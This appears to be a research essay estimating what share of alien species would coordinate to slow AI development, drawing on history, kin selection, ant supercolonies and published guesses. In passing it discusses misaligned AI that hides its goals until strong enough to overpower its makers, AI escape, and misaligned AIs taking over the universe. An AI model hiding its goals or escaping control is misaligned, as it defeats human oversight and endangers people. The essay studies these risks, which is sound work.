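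| Feature removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | China united and Europe stayed divided |
| Heat and cold as obstacles | China still united faster, but Europe became less divided |
| All obstacles, including seas | Europe also united, a few centuries after China |
| Differences in farmland | Almost the same as with no features removed |
| All obstacles and differences in farmland | China and Europe united at a similar pace |

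China has more high ground than Europe, but its mountains don't cut through the large fertile plain in the north. An army that controlled the plain had enough food and soldiers to conquer the rest of China. Europe has several good starting points for a state, such as France, Spain and Britain, separated by mountains or sea.

The simulation leaves out a lot, including alliances and the invention of better weapons. No run shown in the paper produces anything like the Mongol Empire, and states in Africa and the Americas grow too quickly. The simulation also overstates China's stability. Between 221 BCE and 1911, China was unified for 1,142 of 2,132 years, or 54%. A species with a similar history might become able to build AI during a period of division.

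The 30 runs gave very similar results for China and Europe, even though chance decided every war. Reruns of human history since the ice age would all have the Alps and the English Channel, so Europe would probably be divided in most of them. Species on other planets would have different maps. A planet with one large fertile basin might unite early, while one with scattered islands might stay divided until its people had fast ships. The share of species that unite could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of human reruns that do. The simulation also stops at 1500, before steamships and missiles, and it can't show how often a whole planet would unite.

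### Does rivalry drive invention?

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues study Europe's divisions partly because many historians think those divisions made Europe rich. Joel Mokyr argues that the divisions created a competitive market for ideas, which helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Walter Scheidel stresses that no ruler could shut down innovation across the whole continent, and that military competition forced states to improve their institutions. A united empire could suppress troublesome ideas more easily. In China, the civil service examinations also led ambitious people to study the Confucian classics, which were useful for running a farming empire but not for starting a scientific revolution.

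If Mokyr and Scheidel are right, and the same holds for other species, united species may reach AI late or never. Most species that do reach it would be divided, and so would find it hard to slow down.

Suppose half of all intelligent species unite early, and a fifth of these build advanced AI, compared with four fifths of the divided species. Then only 20% of AI-building species are united. If 60% of the united AI-building species and 5% of the divided ones manage a coordinated slowdown, 16% of all AI-building species do so. Ignoring the effect of rivalry on invention would give an estimate of 32.5%.

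This argument is much stronger if united species never reach AI than if they reach it late. A species that takes 10,000 years longer than its neighbours still belongs in a count that covers billions of years. Toby Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach implies that the species would lose only about two millionths of the universe it could have used. To remove united species from the count, stagnation would have to last until they died out. Two thousand years of Chinese history can't show that the empire would never have industrialised if left alone for another twenty thousand.

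The evidence from Europe is also thin, because there has been only one Industrial Revolution. Political division can't be enough for invention on its own, since Southeast Asia had many small, fragile states and didn't industrialise first. A species might also do much of its inventing while divided, then unite before it could build superintelligence. And a singleton could encourage competition within its borders. Bostrom notes that a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

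Rivalry probably makes species with one government rarer among AI builders than among intelligent species generally. Nobody knows how much rarer, and an estimate of the share of species that slow their AI development depends heavily on the answer.

### What a single ruler might want

A government without rivals still has subjects to control, and AI could be very useful for that. Assadi observes that a society's values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age or die, so they might preserve and enforce one set of goals indefinitely. An old dictator who distrusted their heirs could therefore hurry to build AI even without foreign competitors. A sensible dictator would also fear misaligned AI, since it could overthrow them more effectively than any general. But the desire to rule forever might lead them to underestimate that danger.

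A nervous regime might instead ban AI completely. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could let its science and economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might help it stay in power. Such a state could hold back AI for a very long time, but that would be closer to a permanent ban than a slowdown.

Even under one government, ministries, provinces and possible heirs compete for power, and any of them might build AI in secret to get ahead of the others. At the Ming court, for example, a faction of eunuchs controlled the fleets, and many civil officials resented them. A true singleton could by definition suppress such challenges. A weaker world government might not discover that it wasn't a singleton until a faction had nearly finished building a superintelligence.

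A united species can also be wrong about the danger. Bostrom's classification includes a technology that even well-coordinated people would use because they believed its benefits outweighed its risks. A world government could have made the mistake American scientists made in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

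When one country makes a ruinous choice, other countries can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to follow. Bostrom points out that a species under a bad singleton has none of these protections. These protections would help little against a finished superintelligence, but rival countries could help before anyone built one. For example, scientists abroad might publish a warning that a ruler's own scientists were afraid to give.

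A single decision-maker avoids the unilateralist's curse. But a ruler whose advisers say only what the ruler wants to hear may be much less careful than an ordinary builder. In the earlier example, five builders each had a 10% chance of error. A single ruler with about a 40% chance of error would be as dangerous as all five together.

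## Would a different social biology make restraint easier?

Soares suggested in 2022 that a hive-mind species would probably find it easier to align its AI, "since they wouldn't need to rush". He used this to support his wild guess that only a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. A commenter objected that he seemed to assume hive-mind species are possible or common, and asked for evidence. Another reader replied that the hive mind was probably just an example, since Soares expects a fair number of species to be smarter or better coordinated than humans for one reason or another.

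People use "hive mind" for at least three different things. It can mean one mind that controls many bodies, as a brain controls ten fingers. It can mean a colony of close relatives who each have their own brain, as with ants and bees. Or it can mean a species of separate individuals, much like humans but better at keeping promises. Only the first would eliminate the race to develop AI, and only if a single mind ran the whole planet.

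### One mind in many bodies

A planet-wide mind would have no rivals to fear, though it could still misjudge the danger of AI. It would resemble Bostrom's singleton, but without government departments or would-be successors that might build AI in secret.

Nobody has found an animal like this. The nearest thing is an animal's body, whose cells descend from cells that once lived alone. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) explain that for a group to evolve into a single individual, its members must become unable to reproduce without the group and have almost no conflict left among them. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* notes that this has happened both among relatives, such as the cells of an animal, and between unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cell. Evolution elsewhere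 might also join the nervous systems of whole animals, but that is conjecture.

Even then, distance would probably divide the planet among many minds. Sound would take about 16 hours to travel halfway round a planet the size of Earth, and scent would take far longer, so bodies that shared their thoughts by either means could hardly act as one mind across an ocean. A radio signal would cover the same distance in about a fifteenth of a second, but a species invents radio late in its history. By then the planet might have thousands of local minds, and each could race the others to develop AI.

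### Hamilton's rule

Colonies of close relatives at least exist. The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 why natural selection can favour an animal that gives up some of its own offspring to help another. The other animal may carry the same genes, including the genes for helping. Selection favours the act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the other animal, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier they are to share a gene than two animals picked at random.

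Suppose an act leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives a relative 1.5 more. Selection favours the act between clones, where *r* is 1 and the weighted gain of 1.5 exceeds the loss of 1, but not between full siblings, where *r* is 0.5 and the weighted gain is only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

The same weighting shows what relatedness could do to an AI race. Take the earlier example with a 5% chance of disaster, in which a lone builder could expect 5 and its rival −14. Suppose each builder also counts its rival's payoff, multiplied by *r*. Building alone is then worth 5 − 14*r*, while holding back together is still worth 0:

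| Builders | *r* | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 | Value of building alone | What the race becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | More than 1 | −9 | No builder ever gains by racing |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | More than 2 | −2 | A stag hunt |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | More than 4 | 1.5 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| Unrelated | 0 | No benefit is enough | 5 | A prisoner's dilemma |

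This assumes that the builders' feelings follow their genes. Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, not how a thinking creature decides, and humans often make sacrifices for people who aren't related to them. Still, the rule probably applies beyond Earth, because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of genetic material. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Garget reports that the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks biologists' models of cooperation hold across the universe.

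Colonies still have some internal conflict. According to West and colleagues, insect colonies with specialised workers have evolved only where offspring stay to help their parents, and the parents either mate for life or reproduce without sex. A worker whose parents are monogamous is as closely related to a new sibling as to its own offspring, so it loses nothing by raising siblings. But colony members' interests may still conflict over who reproduces. Among *Melipona* bees, 5–14% of individuals develop into would-be queens, far more than the colony can use. Honeybee workers destroy the eggs that other workers lay.

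### Wars between colonies

An AI race would take place between colonies, and relatedness between colonies is close to zero. The Argentine ant provides the best evidence of what that leads to. In its home range it forms colonies a few hundred metres across, but ships and trains have carried it to other continents, where its colonies can keep growing.

*Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) describes the biggest of these supercolonies, which stretches 1,000 km through California, 6,000 km along the coasts of southern Europe and 2,800 km through Australia. The Californian part alone might contain a trillion ants. An ant carried from one end of the supercolony to the other joins the local workers after, at most, a brief inspection. Near San Diego, the supercolony meets three others along borders a few centimetres wide and kilometres long. Fighting between just two of the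 four kills more than a million ants a month. Live Science's *Genocide Rules Ant Warfare* reports that researchers collected the dead every week for six months at the borders of one of the smaller colonies and estimated at least 15 million deaths.

Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, tested this peace and hostility directly. They collected ants from 33 places in southern Europe and put pairs from different places together for ten minutes. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, even if they came from opposite ends of it. When the two ants came from different supercolonies, at least one died in 235 of 241 trials.

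Giraud and colleagues also report that nestmates in a supercolony are no more closely related than ants from distant nests. Their relatedness is effectively zero, yet they cooperate perfectly, which seems to rule out an explanation based on kinship. In *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (2009), Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that kinship could still explain the cooperation if relatedness is measured against all the ants that compete with one another. They found eleven hostile supercolonies along three kilometres of road in Argentina.

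In an invented example, two ants from the same supercolony share a given gene 60% of the time, and two ants picked at random from all eleven supercolonies share it 20% of the time. Two nestmates have a relatedness of zero when measured against their own supercolony, because all its members are equally similar. Their relatedness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5, when measured against the whole population, which is as high as between full siblings. If the supercolonies are the same size, an ant's relatedness to a member of a rival one is about −0.05. Under Hamilton's rule, no benefit to a rival colony could then justify a cost to the ant.

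Colonies with no fellow feeling could still agree to slow down to avoid a shared disaster, because in a stag hunt builders hold back for their own sake. They would be in roughly the position of human states, but would find it harder to learn what their rivals were doing. Moffett calls ant colonies closed societies because ants, unlike people, can't move from one society to another except as parasites. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain, but an ant that crossed into another colony would die before it could pass on any information. Intelligent colonies of this kind would have no defectors and few foreign friends, so they would depend much more on inspectors and satellites.

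A supercolony that covered a whole planet would have no borders to fight over, but its nests might still be unable to coordinate. Another ant researcher, Gordon, denies that supercolonies function as single colonies. Moffett replies that their members accept one another everywhere and attack outsiders, and that this makes them a society. Even if he is right, no ant or group of ants governs the 6,000 km supercolony in Europe. A billion peaceful nests with no way to make joint decisions could still suffer from the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them might build superintelligence, sincerely believing it would help the rest.

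Supercolonies are also rare. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that 15 to 20 of the 12,643 known ant species form them, or less than 0.2%, and that they can't last in evolutionary terms. A selfish mutant, such as a larva that always grows into a queen, could gradually ruin a supercolony. *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) suggests that competition limits this, because supercolonies with many selfish members lose to their neighbours. Vogel and colleagues found that about a third of the supercolonies on their stretch of road were replaced each year.

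Cooperation within a colony may depend on war between colonies. If the same is true elsewhere, the species with the most cooperative groups would tend to have several of them, all hostile to one another. If one colony defeated all the others, its internal cooperation might eventually decay, but evolution usually takes thousands of generations, and an AI slowdown might need only a few.

### Separate individuals who cooperate better

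A species of separate individuals might do better than either ants or humans if its members trusted each other more widely. West and colleagues note that unrelated animals can cooperate when they reward helpers or punish cheats. Humans do this on an enormous scale. Moffett classes both human and ant societies as "anonymous" because their members recognise one another by shared signs and don't need to know each other personally. Chimpanzees and elephants do need to know each other personally, and their societies rarely exceed 100 members.

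A slowdown depends more on how widely cooperation extends than on how strong it is. Argentine ants cooperate more completely than any human nation does, but they kill outsiders on sight. The fire ant has two social forms. *The Organization of Foraging in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta* notes that workers from different colonies often fight if each colony has one queen, but not if the colonies have many. Many-queened colonies also don't defend territories. The same species can therefore be hostile or tolerant towards other colonies depending on how many queens each colony has, and the hostile colonies are the ones whose members are most closely related.

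By analogy, stronger loyalty could make an intelligent species' AI race worse, because fewer laboratory workers would leak information and fewer soldiers would have doubts. A species with weaker loyalties, whose engineers readily told foreigners what their employers were doing, might find a slowdown easier to maintain.

### Lifespan, lies and other traits

Nobody has studied how other biological traits would affect an AI race, so most of what follows is conjecture. Several of these traits could make restraint either easier or harder.

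A longer life should make waiting easier, because fewer members would die before a safe superintelligence could help them. In the earlier example, forty years of safety work that cut the risk from 10% to 5% gained 0.125 percentage points a year, while the loss from human deaths was almost 0.7 points a year. In a species with a tenth of the human death rate, that loss would be about 0.07 points, and selfish members would choose to wait.

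Long-lived leaders would also be replaced less often. That would protect an agreement from new leaders who disliked it, but Vaynman found that changes of leadership make new arms agreements more likely. A species ruled by the same few individuals for 500 years might therefore sign few treaties but keep the ones it signed.

A species with short generations might forget why it had been afraid. Fifty years is about two human generations, but about 125 average lifetimes for an Argentine ant worker. Forgetting can also help, since old enemies might lose their grudges. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that Argentine ants that have fought outsiders are more aggressive the next time they meet any. But their basic hostility doesn't depend on memory. Giraud and colleagues repeated their test after 18 months, when every worker they had collected was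 dead, and the descendants still fought to the death. If an intelligent species inherited its fears this way, it might keep a useful caution for many generations, but it could not quickly acquire a new fear of machines.

A larger population has more individuals who could wrongly decide to go ahead with AI development. A smaller one would be safer in that respect and would presumably invent more slowly. But this risk depends on how many decisions are made independently, so a trillion creatures in three obedient colonies might be safer than a million that each decide for themselves.

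Verification would be much easier in a species that could reliably detect lies. West and colleagues explain that signals stay honest if they are impossible to fake, if faking them does the faker more harm than good, or if both sides want the same thing. Rival builders can't rely on wanting the same thing, but a species whose skin changed colour when it lied would have a signal that was hard to fake. It could also avoid much of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector could ask a laboratory's director "Are you breaking the agreement?" instead of walking through the laboratory and learning its secrets. Governments might respond by keeping their own leaders ignorant, so inspectors would have to question many people. Evolution would also favour liars who deceived themselves first, which would make the signal less reliable.

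Some species might also mind surveillance less than humans do. Honeybees police one another without any central authority by destroying their nestmates' eggs, and West and colleagues write that they do this so efficiently that selection favours workers who don't try to lay. A species with similar instincts might accept inspections that many humans would find intolerable. But honeybees police only their own colony, and the theory West and colleagues cite suggests that complete policing rarely evolves, because each increase in policing brings less benefit.

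Thinking faster wouldn't help by itself, because it would speed up research as well as negotiation. Suppose a species gets its first clear warning ten years before superintelligence and needs fifteen years to agree on a limit. If it did everything twice as fast, it would have five years and need seven and a half. But suppose six of the original ten years are spent building factories, and faster thinking can't shorten that work. A species that thought four times as fast would then have seven years and need fewer than four. Restraint would be easiest for a species with slow industry and quick negotiations. A species that had to consult every nest before deciding anything might instead have fast industry and slow negotiations.

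### Would such species build computers?

Cooperative species affect the count only if they become technological. Ants and termites have lived in highly cooperative colonies for many millions of years, and leaf-cutter ants even grow fungus for food, but no insect species has learned to make fire.

One possible reason is that intelligence comes from dealing with rivals and unreliable friends. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), Kershenbaum says that human intelligence probably has a lot to do with managing relationships, remembering who owes a favour and planning alliances, though he adds that nobody knows much about why human intelligence evolved. A worker whose interests match its sisters' has less use for such skills. Humans fail both of West and colleagues' tests for a completed transition, since they can reproduce outside any particular society and have many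 conflicts within it.

If this explanation is right, the conflicts that make a slowdown hard also helped to produce a species intelligent enough to build AI. Kershenbaum goes further in his book, writing that "violence may be necessary for large-scale cooperation and innovation". The economist Robin Hanson quotes the line in a critical review, *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*. Hanson partly accepts that technology requires social life and language, but he rejects Kershenbaum's claim that the aliens humans eventually meet will resemble humans. He argues that they will have spent millions of years redesigning themselves by then. That criticism matters less here, because a species faces the decision about AI soon after it invents computers, when its traits are still mostly the product of natural selection.

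Intelligence is also not enough for a species to develop technology. Kershenbaum points out that dolphins are clever and form complex alliances, but will never build radio telescopes because they have no hands.

Cultural learning may also explain human technology. No single person could invent a ship or a computer from nothing, but people copy what others know and improve it a little. Large groups that share freely should be good at this, so colonies might have an advantage. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a hypothesis that learning to exploit complex flowers should be more common in bees that live in colonies than in solitary ones, and should increase with the colony's size and lifespan. Learning to open a flower is much simpler than building a computer, but the hypothesis suggests that close cooperation doesn't always make individual learning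 useless.

Selection can also act on the colony as a whole. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once a transition is complete, natural selection no longer acts on the parts individually. Colonies that competed for long enough might therefore become intelligent as colonies, able to form alliances and remember betrayals, even if each member stayed simple. That would be a plausible way for a hive species to become technological, but it would also produce shrewd, rival colonies with no obvious advantage over human states in slowing AI development.

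To avoid an AI race through its biology, a species would have to become intelligent without much rivalry, or become intelligent through rivalry and then extend its cooperation to the whole planet. The theory of natural selection rules out neither. On Earth, though, the only technological species is humans, who live in large societies but quarrel more than some other social species do.

### Who would raise the alarm?

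A harmonious species may also be slower to notice the danger. Human warnings have often begun with one person who disagreed with respected colleagues, as Robert Pollack did when he urged Berg to stop the tumour virus experiment.

Similar minds make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also overlook the same things. Suppose 500 scientists work on AI and each has a 1% chance of recognising the danger in time. If they think independently, the chance that none of them recognises it is less than 1%. If they have only five distinct ways of thinking among them, that chance rises to 95%. Clones wouldn't necessarily think alike, since the cells of one body share their genes and still do very different jobs. A colony could conceivably raise some of its members to be sceptics.

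If one member of a species noticed that its AI was dangerous, the others would still have to listen. Humans often ignore people who raise the alarm, but they seldom kill them for it. Social insects attack strangers and destroy eggs laid by workers. A species that evolved to suppress deviance this thoroughly might silence the one member who had noticed the danger.

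## What share do the arguments support, with only one species observed?

Several people have given numerical estimates of how species fare with advanced AI. Most are offhand guesses, and none is for the share of species that slow their AI development.

Soares's guess that misaligned AI destroys about a third of advanced species covers the widest class of species. He admits he has little argument for it beyond his hunch about better-equipped species and a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". He would be inclined to guess lower, but the only advanced species anyone has observed seems bent on destroying itself.

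Some of the other two thirds would have aligned their AI in a hurry, some would never have built it, and some would have died of something else. So if Soares is right, at most two thirds could have slowed down, and the true figure could be close to zero. He is much gloomier about humans than about species in general. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he tells people that AI has a better than 90% chance of killing their children. He can hold both views only if he thinks humans are unusually bad at handling AI.

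In the comments on the same post, one reader guesses that evolved life controls about half of the universe's resources, and also considers the implications if it controls only a thousandth. Such a share is little help in estimating how many species succeed unless we know how much each one holds. Another reader puts the chance of creating aligned AI at 10%, give or take an order of magnitude, which literally means anywhere from 1% to 100%. If the chance were 10% for every species, at most 10% could have built AI slowly and met all four conditions, which require the AI to be safe.

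### A fictional world that waits

The other guesses concern an invented society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, sets many of his stories in or around a world called dath ilan. A few generations before the stories take place, its leaders learn that advanced AI could destroy them. They slow several technologies, including computing, and hide the reason from the public. About a fifth of the cleverest people pretend to retire and secretly work on the problem.

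A forum reader asked how often human history would produce such a society. The reader imagined running every possible history from the invention of fire to the eve of superintelligence, then keeping only those that looked vaguely like Earth or dath ilan. To count as like dath ilan, a society had to be able to reorganise itself in this way before the danger appeared. One reply estimated that something like 10% of the remaining histories would qualify, with uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude. Most of the 10% came from the possibility that humans had an unusual early history and that societies like dath ilan are the normal result.

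An estimate built like that may be far from any likely answer. For example, someone might see a 10% chance that 90% of these histories resemble dath ilan and a 90% chance that only 1% do. The average is about 10%, even though that person thinks the real share is either 90% or 1%. The question also leaves out histories that resemble neither society. If those made up half of all histories and none led to a slowdown, the share would fall from 10% to 5%.

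In one of Yudkowsky's stories, betting markets give dath ilan's frozen dead a 97% chance of revival. A fan inferred that dath ilan was at least that likely to align its AI, and reported that Yudkowsky agreed. The 97% applies to a society that has already noticed the danger, bound everyone to a limit and kept that limit for generations, so it is a guess about the fourth condition only. It is close to the 95% that one of Kokotajlo's co-authors gave for a future with ten well-managed years of delay. But dath ilan is fictional, so Yudkowsky could make it as competent as the plot required, and he made its average citizen about as clever as himself.

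### Is a 20% chance the same as a 20% share?

The dispute between Soares and Matolcsi began with a reader's comment on Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The reader suggested that branches of humanity that aligned their AI could trade with the misaligned AIs in other branches to get them to spare people, and thought the two kinds of branch should be roughly comparable in number. Soares doubted this, since a 20% chance of success doesn't necessarily mean success in 20% of branches.

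If success needed 75 even-odds coincidences, as in Soares's calculation, only about 3 branches in 10²³ would succeed. He later explained that 75 was the point at which the surviving branches couldn't provide even one star for each lost branch if they gave up everything they owned, and that he hadn't estimated how many coincidences success would need.

When other commenters pressed him, he tentatively guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it from today's starting point would probably take more than 75 coincidences. He thought that starting from fifty years ago would very likely take fewer, because tiny accidents decide which children are conceived, and fifty years is long enough to replace much of the population.

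Matolcsi found the guess about today hard to believe because events could turn out differently in so many ways, and he thought it very unlikely that every route to success was so improbable. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or El Salvador might legalise experiments in designer babies and produce smarter researchers. He is right that the easiest route matters most. If one route needs only ten coincidences, at least one branch in a thousand succeeds, however hard the other routes are.

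Matolcsi, a commenter, tried to refute Soares using Soares's own career as an example. Chance decided whether Soares or a sibling was born. If his work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, that accident changed the odds by the same amount, which is far more than 3 in 10²³. Even over ten years, avoiding one illness might give him an extra week of work, which would change the odds by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi concluded that if Soares thought his work mattered much less than this, he should be buying bed nets against malaria.

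This argument has a gap, which the commenter partly acknowledged. The one in ten billion is an average over all the situations Soares might be in. Nearly all of it could come from situations where the outcome is close, and in a doomed world his work might change nothing. Soares made much the same point in reply, saying that he is motivated by the worlds where his choices matter, whether or not he is in one.

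Neither man's figure for the present branches matters much for the share of all technological species, because that count starts long before today. Soares combines a tiny share of successes from a doomed Earth with a guess that two thirds of species avoid destroying themselves. These numbers are consistent because they have different starting points. But his distinction between a chance and a share also applies to all technological species. Someone can be 20% confident that a random species will slow down while believing that the true share is almost certainly much higher or much lower than 20%.

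### What one species can teach

Statisticians have a standard way to show how much a single case should change an estimate. Start by treating every possible share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which makes the average estimate 50%. Now observe one randomly chosen species that fails to slow down. High shares become less plausible, because failures would be rare if most species succeeded. The probability that the true share is below *x* becomes

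1 − (1 − *x*)²

The average estimate falls to one third, and the middle 95% of the probability runs from about 1% to 84%. If the species had succeeded, the average would have risen to two thirds, with a range of about 16% to 99%. Even with ten species observed, three of them successful, the range would still be roughly 11% to 61%.

With only one species observed, the estimate depends more on the starting assumption than on the observation. The seemingly neutral assumption that every share is equally likely makes a share above 90% as plausible as one below 10%. Someone could just as reasonably assume that every pass rate is equally likely for each of the four conditions for a slowdown, and that the four rates are unrelated. The average pass rate for each condition is then 1/2, and the average overall share is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

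| What one treats as equally likely | Estimate with no cases | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every overall share | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Every pass rate, for each of four conditions | 6% | 5% | 20% |

A pessimist who starts at 6%, as in the second row, already expects humans to fail, so a failure would hardly change their estimate for other species. If humans did complete a slowdown, that estimate would more than triple.

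Humans have neither succeeded nor failed so far, so there is no result to enter in the table. The only early evidence is that people have given many warnings but agreed on no limits. Suppose 50% of the species that eventually slow down look like this at the same stage, as do 80% of those that never slow down. Someone who began by treating every share as equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance that humans succeed from 50% to 38%, but their estimate for other species only from 50% to 46%.

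The fact that humanity hasn't failed yet doesn't count in its favour, because the same is true of every species that asks this question before building superintelligence, including those that are about to fail.

One might hope to learn more by assuming that humans are typical. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* makes this kind of assumption about how well different civilizations would use the resources of space. It argues that if nobody knows how human ancestry changes the answer, humanity's descendants should get the same estimate as anyone else's. It also suggests that species might resemble one another because only a narrow range of creatures may be able to evolve into space travellers. The more alike they are, the more we could learn about the others by studying human politics closely.

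But being typical is a weak constraint, because a species picked at random has a one-in-two chance of falling outside the middle half of any ranking. The human record is also hard to interpret, even as evidence about humans alone. The same essay quotes DiGiovanni, who wrote in 2021 about whether aliens would be more compassionate than people and complained that "our data consists of only one sample". He noted that humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. The evidence on slowing AI is similarly mixed, since people have both warned about AI and raced to develop it.

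### Causes that every species shares

Some causes of success or failure differ from one species to the next, such as the number of governments or the location of mountains. Those differences average out across billions of species. Other causes may be the same everywhere, in which case they would not average out.

The difficulty of alignment is probably the most important factor that species share. Mathematics is the same on every planet, and although another species might design its AI differently, it would face many of the same problems in controlling something cleverer than itself. Suppose the safety work is equally likely to take every species ten years or every species a hundred, and that 40% of species could hold a limit for ten years but only 2% could hold one for a hundred. The expected share is 21%, but the true share is either 40% or 2%. If alignment turned out to be impossible,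 the share would be zero however restrained species were, and even the wisest could only ban superintelligence permanently.

A shared cause also correlates the outcomes of species that never meet. If two species had independent 21% chances, both would succeed about 4% of the time. In this example both succeed 8% of the time, because each tends to succeed when the problem is easy. Observing one success would therefore raise the estimate for every other species from 21% to 38%, and observing one failure would lower it to 16%.

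In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares uses this kind of link to object to a proposal for mutual insurance, in which species that align their AI would use some of their resources to rescue the others. He argues that failures are correlated across the pool, which makes premiums high, as they would be for an insurer whose customers all live on one flood plain. Soares thinks a good part of the danger to humans comes from the possibility that dath ilan could handle the problem but Earth is nowhere near able to. In that case, Earth would gain little by joining a pool of species much like itself.

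Other causes could also affect most species in the same way. If computing is cheap wherever there is silicon, caps on it will be hard to enforce everywhere. If misaligned AI usually gives an alarming but survivable warning, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, most species might notice the danger in time, but few would if it usually hides its goals until it is strong enough to overpower them. Humans don't yet know which is true, even on Earth.

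### A worked estimate

An estimate can at least show which unknowns matter. Suppose that 10% of the species that build AI have a single government and the rest are divided. Let 60% of the united species and 5% of the divided ones complete a coordinated slowdown. The overall share is

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.5%

If 40% of AI-building species are united, it rises to 27%.

The success rates are judgements, but the four conditions show roughly what they require. A species that met each condition 88% of the time, given that it had met the earlier ones, would succeed about 60% of the time, while one that met each 47% of the time would succeed about 5% of the time. For humans, the figures from Plan A's supporters implied a 4–17% chance of adopting the plan and avoiding catastrophe, so 5% is near the pessimistic end for a species with rival powers. There is no comparable estimate for united species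 because nobody has observed one.

The next table varies the success rates:

| Success rates | 10% of AI builders united | 40% of AI builders united |
|---|---|---|
| United 60%, divided 5% | 10.5% | 27% |
| United 30%, divided 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| United 60%, divided 1% | 6.9% | 24.6% |
| United 60%, divided 20% | 24% | 36% |

The rate for divided species matters most when united species are rare. Raising it from 5% to 20% more than doubles the result in the first column but increases the result in the second by only a third. The human attempt is therefore more useful as evidence if nearly all species that build AI are divided among rival powers, as they would be if rivalry brings AI sooner.

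More extreme assumptions are easy to defend. If only 1% of AI-building species are united and only 1% of the divided ones succeed, the share is about 1.6%. If 60% are united and 10% of the divided ones succeed, it is 40%. The historical and theoretical arguments don't rule out either result. They count more heavily against shares close to zero or 100%. Rival powers would have to succeed routinely at something humans have never done for the share to approach 100%, and a share close to zero would require even united species to fail almost every time.

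The estimate also provides a check on the published guesses. If only 10.5% of species slow down, about 63% of the others would have to escape destruction by AI in some other way for Soares to be right, such as by finding alignment easy or never building superintelligence. Someone who believes that hurried species nearly always lose control can therefore accept his figure only if they also believe that slowdowns are common or that many species never build superintelligence. The commenter's 10% chance of aligned AI is slightly below 10.5%, so it would leave no room for any hurried species to succeed.

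### Who gets counted, and how heavily

So far each AI-building species has counted once. Changing that rule can move the answer as much as changing the success rates. The table starts from 10.5% and makes one change at a time:

| Change | New share |
|---|---|
| Also count species that never build advanced AI, if they are a third of the total | 7% |
| Let a third of divided species destroy themselves before they reach AI | 12.9% |
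| Count only civilizations that expand into space, if half of the slow-built AIs stay home and all the others expand | 5.5% |
| Weight by resources, if each slow-built AI holds twice as much as each of the others | 19% |

Leaving out species that never build AI always raises the share, because none of them could count as having built AI slowly. It also removes species that permanently banned AI, which are among the most cautious. Including species that never build AI makes sense for estimating how often species show restraint, but not for finding powerful partners in ECL.

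The second change is a filter that removes some species before the count begins. A reader of Soares's essay argued that a substantial share of the alternative histories of the last century end in nuclear war or something similar. A species with one government has less reason to fight such a war, so united species would make up a larger share of the survivors. Rivalry could have the opposite effect if it makes divided species invent AI sooner. Humans can't measure this filter from their own survival, because they could only observe a history in which they survived.

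Robin Hanson, the economist who reviewed Kershenbaum's book, calls civilizations that spread rapidly through space "loud", and those that stay small or die out "quiet". The loud ones would end up with nearly all the resources. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a summary of estimates by Hanson and others, according to which humanity's descendants should expect to meet other expanding civilizations eventually. If humans stay at home, aliens will eventually colonise this region. A quiet species therefore leaves its share of the universe to loud civilizations, which may be misaligned AIs.

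It isn't clear whether careful species would be quieter. A government that had spent fifty years suppressing dangerous AI might not want colonies too distant to inspect. But its aligned superintelligence could perhaps solve that problem, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. The same essay suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space, which developers could remove once they had an AI that accepted correction. If many species did this, many misaligned AIs would stay at home, and AIs built slowly would make up a larger share of the loud civilizations.

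Among loud civilizations, a species loses little territory from the slowdown itself. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would already have reached Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, even if rivals take some of them. A fifty-year slowdown would lose at most one part in two million. At that rate, a united species that reached AI ten million years late could lose up to a tenth.

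Soares's guesses give misaligned AIs both a share of territory and a share of species, and the two shouldn't be confused. He once imagined a humanity that never built superintelligence, and gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take over its region, a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep it. Misaligned AIs therefore account for 37.5% of the takeovers, which is the share of territory, although he thinks they destroy a third of advanced species. He warned that his numbers might be inconsistent, so the difference may mean nothing.

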